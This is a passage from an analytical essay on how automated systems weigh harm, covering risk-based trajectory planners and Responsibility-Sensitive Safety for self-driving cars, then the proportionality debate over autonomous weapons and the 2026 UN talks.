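Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist crossing its path at 5 metres per second, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg. Her velocity changes by about 10.5 metres per second, and the car's by about 0.6.

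The second formula turns this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers estimated c₀, c₁ and c_area from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The value of c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. H is then the probability that the person suffers at least a serious injury. For each person and path, the planner keeps only the highest value that p × H reaches at any moment.

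The researchers left property damage out of the model, as well as age, gender and other personal characteristics, which German and EU law forbid cars to consider. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their scale measures the chance of "at least a serious injury", so it counts a death the same as a serious leg fracture that heals. The Munich model in effect sets k, the ratio from the German lorry example, to 1.

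### Five principles in one formula

When at least one path is valid, the planner compares paths using a weighted cost function that combines risk, discomfort and slow progress, so a shorter journey can outweigh a small increase in risk. If no path is valid, the planner compares them on risk alone.

The maximum acceptable risk works almost like a hard constraint. In the researchers' example, a car is not allowed to overtake a group of cyclists because the risk is too high and it can stay behind them instead. The car may exceed the limit only if every alternative would too. The limit cannot be zero, because a car that accepted no risk of collision would never move.

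The risk part of the cost combines four further principles:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

Each w is a weight that someone has to choose.

| Principle | Term | How the planner calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total risk | J_B | Everyone's risk, added up and divided by the number of people |
| Equal treatment | J_E | The average difference in risk between two people |
| Priority for the worst-off | J_M | The greatest harm H that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of 1 or more |
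| Responsibility | J_R | Each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for the danger (from 0 to just under 1), then added up |

The third principle comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare under them. The planner applies it to the severity of a crash and ignores its probability, so a one in a million chance of a terrible injury counts as much as a one in ten chance of the same injury. Raising the harm to the power γ reduces this effect by shrinking the whole term. With γ at 3, a harm of 0.5 counts as 0.125.

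Under the responsibility principle, the planner gives less weight to people who bring danger into traffic. The researchers give three grounds for this. First, a road user may break a traffic rule, which the planner detects by working out where each person could legally go and checking whether a collision would happen outside that area. Second, drivers bear a small responsibility just for using a heavy, fast machine. Third, a driver who runs into the car ahead could have done more to prevent the crash than the driver in front. The researchers hope the principle will discourage pedestrians from relying on self-driving cars to stop when they step into the road.

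The formula in the preprint appears to contain a slip, because J_B divides the risks by the number of people but J_R does not. If only a passenger and a cyclist are involved and the cyclist's r is 0.6, her risk gets a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 from these two terms, so together they reward the car for endangering her. Geisslinger and colleagues say they chose the weights to prevent this. Dividing J_R by the number of people as well would solve the problem.

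### A passenger, a cyclist and two paths

The principles can conflict. In a simplified example, a car can pass a cyclist closely (path A) or move out towards oncoming traffic (path B).

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the passenger | 0.010 | 0.033 |
| Expected harm to the cyclist | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Total | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Expected harm to the worst-off person | 0.050 | 0.034 |

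The total favours path A, and priority for the worst-off favours path B. Suppose the planner considers only these two principles, giving the total a weight of w and priority for the worst-off a weight of 1 − w. Path A then scores 0.060w + 0.050(1 − w), and path B scores 0.067w + 0.034(1 − w), where lower is better. Path A has the lower score only if w is above about 70%.

That figure depends on details that look technical. The Munich planner averages the risks instead of adding them, which halves the first term when there are two people, so it chooses path A only if w is above about 82%. Adding eight bystanders who face no risk shrinks the average again and raises the figure to about 96%. A car with w set at 90% would therefore pass the cyclist closely on an otherwise empty street but give her more room if eight people were standing safely nearby.

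The other principles can also determine which path the car takes. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the designers set r to 0.5, her risk counts half as much towards the total. With totals instead of averages, the car then takes path A once w is above about 52%. If the maximum acceptable risk is 0.04, path A is not valid, and the car takes path B whatever the weights.

The example uses expected harm to measure the worst-off person's position, whereas the planner uses only severity. If a collision with the cyclist would be equally severe on both paths but less likely on path B, the planner's worst-off term would be the same for both and would not favor path B. The term favors one path for her sake only when a crash on that path would be less severe, for example because the car would be moving more slowly.

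Equal treatment can also lead the planner to increase one person's risk without reducing the other's. Suppose a path C leaves the cyclist's expected harm at 0.050, as on path A, but raises the passenger's to the same level. The average risk rises by 0.020, but the difference of 0.040 between the two people disappears. If J_B and J_E have equal weights and the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, the planner prefers path C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. With two people, designers can avoid it by giving equality less than half the weight of average risk.

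### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which did not consider risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers designed others to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to all the principles they tested.

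Most risks were close to zero with every planner, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. They exposed the car to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists, whose risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks, because a collision does more harm to someone who isn't protected by a vehicle.

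These results support the claim that a car can protect others while adding little risk for its passengers, but the test partly favours the planner. The researchers measured risk with the same model that the planner minimises, so the planner should do well on that measure even if the model is wrong. Accidents in the simulation are a more independent check, and they broadly confirmed the pattern. The exception was that pedestrians and cyclists benefited much less, suffering similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to unavoidable errors in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

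The test also left out the responsibility principle. The simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers could not sensibly hold them responsible. Nobody can tell from these simulations whether the principle would make people behave more carefully.

### Who sets the weights

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticize the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to a summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose one another in certain situations.

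A planner's principles can reasonably conflict, because paths A and B differ in ways that matter morally and a planner with only one principle would ignore some of them. But the choice of path then depends on how the principles are weighted, and Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend any weights. They used equal weights to test the planner, and they want a consensus among all road users to set the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently.

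Letting each owner set the weights would be a bad approach. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that owners would lower the passenger's risk, and the cyclist beside the car would have no say. A legislature could represent the cyclist, but it would need to know how people want to trade small risks against each other, which the Moral Machine did not measure.

Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book on how to regulate such dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, quotes their view that "we the people have to decide who to save". A public decision about weights would be more legitimate than a manufacturer's. But few people could judge a value for w_E on its own, so voters would need to see what each setting does in cases such as paths A and B.

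### Whether a car can estimate risk well enough

In the example, the totals differ by only 0.007. They would be equal if the cyclist's expected harm on path A were 0.057 instead of 0.050, a difference of 14%. Real estimates could easily be off by more. The Munich planner accounts for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for errors in detecting them or in controlling the car.

Detection errors can make the weights irrelevant. A planner relying on the predictions of Uber's software in Tempe would have put the probability of hitting Elaine Herzberg close to zero until 1.5 seconds before the crash, so no choice of weights could have protected her.

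Responsibility is even harder to estimate than risk. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who steps into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life. A car's sensors may detect the same movement in both cases, and the formula would reduce the weight given to both lives equally.

The researchers reply that perfect information will never be available and that engineers should still use what they have. They are right that a planner without risk estimates is no fairer. It still decides how close to pass a cyclist, and in the simulations it exposed everyone to more danger. Poor estimates are therefore a reason to be cautious about small differences between them. A planner could, for example, treat totals within 20% of each other as equal and use the other principles to decide, which here means choosing path B.

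### Whose view of the risk counts

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection. The Munich planner estimates every risk using the car's information, but other people have different information. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a van through the driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The car has measured the gap precisely and calculated that the move is safe, but the van driver did not see it coming and may be frightened.

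Their point about information is sound, but they also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a crash would injure each side. That claim seems mistaken, since the Munich harm model uses the masses of both sides and has separate formulas for people inside and outside vehicles.

One planner for self-driving cars has three settings. The egoistic setting minimises the risk that others pose to the car, based on what the car knows. The altruistic setting minimises the risk that the car poses to others, based on what they can predict about the car. The collective setting minimises the average of these two risks. Tests of the planner covered 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from recordings of an American motorway.

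Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did.

The collective setting, which considers other people's point of view, also changed how the car drove, but did not always make it drive more cautiously. The car accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind both vehicles.

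However, the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand at a low, medium or high level, because models that estimate it are still at an early stage. A real car would have to estimate what the van driver has noticed. The simulated drivers also did not react to the car, although drivers' reactions are the main reason their beliefs affect safety. A surprised van driver may swerve, making the manoeuvre less safe than the car calculated. If she does not react, her ignorance does not make a collision more likely, and the harm to her is fright. Fright matters too, but designers who count it as part of the risk of injury are combining two different harms.

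### Training a car to keep risk low

The planners described so far score each path while driving. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead trained a neural network to choose the car's speed and position. They call the system EthicAR.

The network learned by trial and error in a simulator. It earned rewards for progress, keeping to the desired speed and driving smoothly, with 25 points for reaching the destination. It lost 10 points for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Separately, the researchers calculated an ethical cost from three of the Munich principles (total risk, equal treatment and priority for the worst-off). The network had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average accumulated cost below a limit.

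The training method turns the limit into a penalty by subtracting λ × (cost − limit) from the reward. It raises λ as long as the cost exceeds the limit, so the penalty for risky driving grows until the network avoids it. Because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, training also draws more often on the situations the network had rated worst.

They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 new ones. For comparison, they also trained a selfish version, whose cost function included only the risk to the car, and a standard version, whose cost function did not include risk.

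| Version | Cost limit | Average risk to the car | Average risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

The ethical version exposed others to less risk than the selfish one at every limit. In one scene, a car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to squeeze past, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist.

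Li and Okhrin also conclude that taking account of the risk to others makes the car itself safer. The table supports this at limits of 0.6 and 0.75 but not at 1.0, and the comparison is not quite fair. The selfish version only had to keep its own risk below the limit, not minimize it. The ethical cost is a sum of three terms, so the same limit may have been stricter for the ethical version. The selfish version's own risk rose when the limit was tightened, which suggests that differences between training runs explain part of the result. Risk also varied widely between scenes.

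Unlike the Munich planner, a trained network can stay within its risk limit and still take a large risk in one situation, because the limit applies to the average over many journeys. If the car passes a cyclist too closely, an investigator can recalculate how the Munich planner scored each path, but cannot read the reason from a network's weights. However, the network can learn to avoid danger early, because its training also counts risks that arise later in the journey.

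### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

All these methods require someone to put numbers on harm to different people. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye (2017), avoids this with a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS specifies a car's duties to others, and a car that meets them is acceptable even if someone else crashes into it.

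The researchers start by observing that no car can rule out every accident. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them steers into it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. The researchers also doubt that test drives can prove a car safe. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and the researchers expect the public to demand that machines do a thousand times better. Demonstrating this would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

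They therefore turn to the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS expresses one interpretation of it in five rules:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

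*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the result as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving combined with a permission to drive assertively. The boundary between aggressive and assertive driving depends on what a society accepts.

The first rule leads to a formula for the smallest safe gap to the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at up to b_f while the rear car keeps accelerating at up to a during its response time and then brakes at b_r or harder. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

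Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car accelerates to 22 metres per second and covers 21 metres. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its braking distance falls to 40.3 metres and the required gap to 36.3 metres.

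A car that keeps this gap and responds properly when it becomes too small will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to the minimum. At that moment the rear car still has just enough room to stop, and RSS requires it to begin its response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that verifies every step of a proof, to check this reasoning for cars in the same lane. RSS has similar rules for sideways distances and junctions.

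### The trade-off inside the parameters

RSS still trades safety against traffic flow, through the values chosen for ρ, a, b_r and b_f. If cars are 4.5 metres long and all keep exactly the minimum gap at 20 metres per second, one lane carries about 1,180 cars an hour when that gap is 56.5 metres and about 1,760 when it is 36.3 metres.

The shorter gap is safe only if the rear car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road where it manages only 4 m/s², a car that started 36.3 metres behind could hit the one in front at about 28 mph in the worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore allow different values for rain, ice and snow.

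Engineers face the same choice when they set a value for the front car's braking, because the rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If they assume a very high value, the rear car must treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic no longer flows. If they assume too low a value, the proof fails when the front car brakes harder than that. At 20 metres per second, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 stops in 5 metres less than the formula allows for.

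Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, which would make the choice public. This would also benefit Mobileye, which sells driving systems, by giving it an official formula for showing when its product was not to blame.

The duties also reflect a decision about whose mistakes count. The rules for following distance forbid the front car to brake harder than b_f, but they don't require it to have a good reason for braking. A car that stops for a shadow within that limit therefore breaks none of these rules, and the driver who runs into it is responsible. Rear-end collisions can be the main danger for a cautious car, as the Uber test cars showed. RSS specifies how the following driver can avoid one, but it gives the makers of the front car little reason to prevent false interventions.

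RSS avoids conflicts between duties partly by leaving some duties out. A driver about to be hit from behind can sometimes escape by accelerating. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making this a duty but rejected the idea because it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. Leaving it out lets a car check every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. This makes the calculation fast and the proof possible, but it gives less protection to someone who might have escaped by accelerating.

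### How far a duty of care settles dilemmas

The same idea also covers dilemmas. A car that keeps its distance and slows down where visibility is limited rarely gets into one. If another person's mistake puts it in danger anyway, the fifth rule requires it to take evasive action, but only if the manoeuvre also respects its duties to everyone else. If there is no such manoeuvre, it brakes and stays on course. Nobody has to decide whose life is worth more, because the car is never allowed to endanger a bystander to save someone else.

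RSS settles many of the standard examples. If a pedestrian runs into the road and the car could avoid them only by swerving onto a pavement with people on it, the car brakes in its lane. The German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people leads to the same result. RSS also avoids a flaw in Uber's design, because the duty to brake continues even when braking can no longer prevent the crash.

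The drawback of RSS is that the car ignores how much harm it could prevent. Suppose three cyclists fall in front of it and each has a 60% chance of dying if it brakes in its lane. If it steered towards the pavement instead, a pedestrian there would have a 5% chance of dying. Steering would lower the expected number of deaths from 1.8 to 0.05, but RSS forbids it because it would breach the duty to the pedestrian. The Munich planner would probably steer. People who think that nobody may be made a target will accept the RSS rule when the risks are similar, but a 5% risk to one person against a 60% risk to each of three is a hard case for them.

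In some other situations, the duty of care provides no guidance at all. If a tyre bursts without warning and the car can slide into one of two people, it has the same duty to both and has not breached it. RSS provides no basis for choosing between them. It also doesn't rank paths A and B if both keep the required distances, although the cyclist's expected harm is about 50% higher on path A. Most everyday shifting of risk happens within the limits that the duties set.

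The duty of care also depends on the kind of weighing it is supposed to replace. Courts decide case by case what "reasonable care" means. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if the burden of taking a precaution would have been less than the expected harm of going without it. Under RSS, regulators make that comparison in advance, when they choose the parameters, so the car does not have to make it on the road.

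A car could combine the two methods by first discarding every path that breaks a duty, then choosing among the rest by weighing everyone's risk. It would choose path B if the designers gave enough weight to the cyclist, and no weighting could send it onto the pavement as long as it had a lawful alternative. If every path broke a duty, as with the burst tyre, the car would have to rely on the weights. Regulators would have to approve both the parameters and the weights, but on most journeys the weights would decide between paths with much smaller differences in risk.

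## Autonomous weapons and the judgement of proportionality

Armed forces use weapons to hurt people, whereas the designers of both car planners want nobody to get hurt. The law of war accepts that attacks on soldiers and military equipment will sometimes kill civilians too, but the rule of proportionality makes an attack unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The rule comes from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, but countries that never joined the treaty, such as the United States, also accept a duty of proportionality.

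An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. Either someone judges proportionality before the launch, for targets that nobody has yet seen, or the weapon has to make that judgement in flight.

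### A comparison without a common scale

Suppose destroying a bridge would delay an enemy column by two days and probably kill three people who live beside it. The commander must decide whether three deaths are excessive for that delay, and the proportionality rule provides no common measure for the two. The comparison is easier if the target is a rocket launcher that is about to kill 20 people in a town, because there are lives on both sides, but most military advantages are more like the delay and cannot be counted directly in lives.

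A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes prosecutor doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage against civilian injury in the same way. It proposed asking what a reasonable military commander would have decided. This standard rules out extreme answers but leaves a wide range of acceptable ones.

Proportionality is a different duty from distinction, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians. Distinction is mostly a question of fact, though it can be very difficult, since a surrendering soldier is no longer a lawful target and a civilian who takes up arms may become one. Engineers can collect images, record the right answers and count a classifier's mistakes. Nobody can record the right answers for proportionality, because experts who agree on every fact may still disagree about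 what is excessive.

The acceptable risk to civilians also changes during a battle. Destroying a tank that blocks the only road to a besieged town may justify some risk to civilians in the morning. If the siege has ended by the afternoon, it may justify almost none, even though the tank looks the same to the weapon's camera.

### How armed forces put part of the judgement into procedure

American forces use a method called collateral damage estimation. Staff check which civilian buildings the blast could reach, then see whether a smaller bomb, another fuse or another angle of attack would spare them. If people would still be in danger, staff estimate the casualties from the size of each building and the number of people it usually holds.

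Suppose a bomb would affect 500 square metres of a block of flats and kill half the people in that area. If the flats hold four people per 100 square metres at night and one by day, the estimate is 10 deaths at night (500 × 0.04 × 0.5) and 2.5 by day. Attacking at noon rather than at night would avoid three quarters of the expected deaths. But the estimate relies on typical occupancy, so it would miss 30 relatives who had fled there the week before.

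The number of civilians a strike is expected to kill determines who may approve it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

A casualty level of this kind is a threshold for referring the decision to someone more senior. The proportionality test still applies above and below it. Killing five civilians to destroy one truck may be excessive, although five is far below 30, and a strike that kills 31 may be lawful if the expected military advantage is great enough.

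Limits on place, time and target type also help by keeping the situation close to the one the commander assessed. The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects. Suppose a commander sends a similar drone over 4 square kilometres of empty farmland and expects at most one civilian death in 50 strikes. Few people would call that excessive. Six hours later, families fleeing along a nearby road stop for the night beside a radar, and a strike would kill eight of them. A commander who saw them would probably call off the strike, but the drone would attack because it detects only radar signals. Limiting the flight to 30 minutes would make this less likely, but the drone would also miss more radars.

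GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, would make such limits general practice. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of targets a weapon can attack on its own, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. The weapon should also not be able to significantly change its mission through machine learning without human intervention.

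### Who wants a human to judge

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty with stricter limits on autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning those that target people and limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. This would exclude objects such as buses, which may carry soldiers one day and only civilians the next. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers.

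These limits mainly help with distinction. A tank can be parked next to a school, so the ICRC also insists on human judgement and control. Many states and the Stop Killer Robots coalition hold similar views.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, by contrast, argues that machines may apply the rules of war if they do so at least as well as human soldiers, and he expects that they could eventually do better. Russia also sees humanitarian advantages in autonomous weapons. Its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of a September 2026 meeting at the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

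American policy is somewhere in between. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each strike. American officials have said that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, so a commander's decision to launch a drone for 30 minutes could be enough.

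States also disagree about whether the law already requires human judgement. The 2025 draft calls "context-appropriate human judgement and control" necessary to ensure that these weapons comply with international law, including proportionality. According to a second United Nations transcript, Türkiye later stated that references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

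The disagreement matters most for a weapon that performs well. A weapon that obeyed the existing rules without human judgement would be lawful if that judgement is only a means of obeying them, but unlawful, however accurate it was, if human judgement is a separate duty.

### Whether a machine could weigh lives against military advantage

The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments that the law requires, Anews reports. The philosopher Linda Eggert argues that moral judgement involves recognising moral reasons, weighing them in new situations, and wanting to get the answer right. She thinks current AI systems lack these capacities, which may count against letting them decide whom to harm even when they would cause less harm.

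Arkin would answer that soldiers have these capacities and still commit atrocities. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire even when that risks its destruction.

Arkin has also designed an "ethical governor", software that blocks a strike unless it satisfies rules written in advance. It looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least civilian harm, then checks whether the remaining harm is acceptable given the target's military importance. Someone has to tell the software how important the target is and how much harm that importance justifies, so the governor applies a value trade-off that people have already made. This is a weakness in the case of the besieged town, where the tank's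 importance changes after the programmers have finished.

Arkin's standard requires autonomous weapons to achieve results at least as good as those of humans. It is easier to apply to some results than to others. Suppose human crews destroy 100 radars and kill 20 civilians.

- One machine destroys 100 radars and kills 12 civilians. It is better whatever value anyone puts on a radar.
- Another destroys 130 radars and kills 26 civilians. Whether that is better depends on whether 30 more radars are worth six more lives.

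The first machine avoids the trade-off, as the restrained defibrillator settings in MADIT-RIT did, because nobody has to give anything up. The second machine does make a trade-off, and no amount of testing could show that it struck the right balance. Even the first machine's total of 12 deaths is incomplete evidence that its attacks were lawful, because the law applies to each attack separately, and 11 of those people might have died in a single strike on an unimportant radar.

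The claim that machines cannot weigh values is a good reason not to let them decide how much civilian harm a military advantage justifies. It is a weaker objection to a machine that applies a commander's limits in empty farmland, where almost any standard would give the same answer.

### Dignity and death by algorithm

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject them even if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a human being should make the decision to kill. On this view, a machine that kills people because they match a target profile treats them as data, and no human considers whether they should live.

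Ordinary weapons also often kill without anyone considering the victim as an individual. An artillery crew firing at a position 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there, and a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it. Many people condemn landmines, but mainly because they kill civilians for decades after a war. Human deliberation doesn't guarantee respect either. The German court that struck down the law allowing hijacked airliners to be shot down found that it violated human dignity, even though a minister would have made the decision personally.

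The dignity argument is more persuasive against a weapon that picks out individuals, for example by their face, clothing or way of walking. An artillery crew decides to attack a particular position, but when a weapon searches for people who fit a profile, nobody has decided to attack the particular person it finds. Someone who fits the profile by mistake has no one to surrender or appeal to. A drone that destroys an unattended radar doesn't raise this problem, so the argument supports the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people much better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. In its working paper, the ICRC bases its case for that ban on practical dangers, including the spread of these weapons to police forces, armed groups and criminals, so people can accept the case without accepting a particular theory of dignity.

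### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is wrong to fight with weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. The programmers of a sufficiently independent machine cannot foresee everything it will do, and they may have warned the army about its limits. The commander does not control which target it picks. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

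Governments dispute whether such a gap exists. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told reporters that some states want new rules to close accountability gaps, while Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. Under the 2025 draft, responsibility cannot pass to machines. That does not establish which person is to blame, but another clause would prohibit using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. A commander who launched such a weapon anyway would be at fault for the launch, even without choosing the target. Sparrow's gap would remain mainly where a weapon had passed every test and then did something nobody could have expected.

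Human decisions often go unpunished too. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the operators had watched the wrong man's car for hours. The Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised payments to the family. A state can compensate victims without finding someone to blame, whether a person or a program chose the target. Using a machine to choose targets could remove the possibility of punishment, but armies already punish sparingly.

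Eggert asks what to do if autonomous weapons reduce harm but make wrongs harder to redress. Suppose soldiers would wrongfully kill 100 civilians in a war and could be held responsible for every death, while machines would kill 60 and nobody could be held responsible for any. Eggert thinks accountability has value of its own, so the war fought by soldiers would be preferable if the numbers were equal. But she finds it troubling to prefer more deaths just so that the victims' families can hold someone responsible. People want wrongs redressed because the victims had a right not to suffer them, so preventing the wrong should be the first concern. She leaves open how much weight accountability deserves and suggests that it may vary by case.

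Her reasoning is convincing as long as the 60 deaths do not depend on who is accountable, but they might. A commander who risks no blame may launch machines more often and check less carefully. If armies launched twice as many attacks, the 60 deaths would become 120, and the machines would have increased deaths overall. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons because they reduce harm therefore has a reason to care about accountability, even if it has no value in itself.

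### A human with twenty seconds

Many governments and companies promise to keep a human in the loop, so that someone must approve each strike. The operator of Uber's test car could not correct the software in the last second, and military operators can face similar time pressure. In March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile homing in on the battery, and the soldiers had little time to question that classification.

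Time can also be short because an army wants to attack many targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked suspected militants in Gaza. His sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examine targets independently.

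Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes. But if the officers' account is accurate, the person approving a strike made only a small part of the proportionality judgement, because someone more senior had already set the number of civilian deaths allowed and software had proposed the target.

An army can truthfully say that a human approved every strike even if that person had too little time and information to catch most of the system's errors. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and badly underestimates the civilian deaths in 100 of them. An analyst with ten minutes and live video for each strike might notice 80 of these errors and let 20 strikes through. With 20 seconds and only a number on a screen, the same analyst might notice 10 and let 90 through.

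Besides noticing errors, the analyst must compare the expected civilian deaths with the military advantage. A screen showing "expected civilian deaths 4, limit 5" encourages the analyst to check that 4 is less than 5. The limit and the software that produced the 4 then determine the trade-off. People chose the limit, perhaps carefully and with legal advice, but without knowing what this particular strike would achieve.

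An army could keep more of the judgement with the analyst by having the analyst write down the military advantage before the screen shows any estimate. It could also show the video on which the estimate is based and set a minimum time for each decision. These steps slow down the attack, and speed is often why the army bought the system. The 2025 draft calls for states to reduce automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, but does not set a minimum decision time.

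A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, and the crew could die if a human had to approve the response carefully first. A human can still judge proportionality beforehand, by deciding when to switch the defence on in waters where civilian aircraft are unlikely to be near. In a planned attack on a house, the army usually creates the time pressure itself.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

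Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument, including a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. In August, the ICRC had objected that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature and did not ban weapons that target people.

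Support for negotiating a treaty was broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that it launch negotiations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports.

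In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the proposal became weaker. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the final night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, which were removed by half past three.

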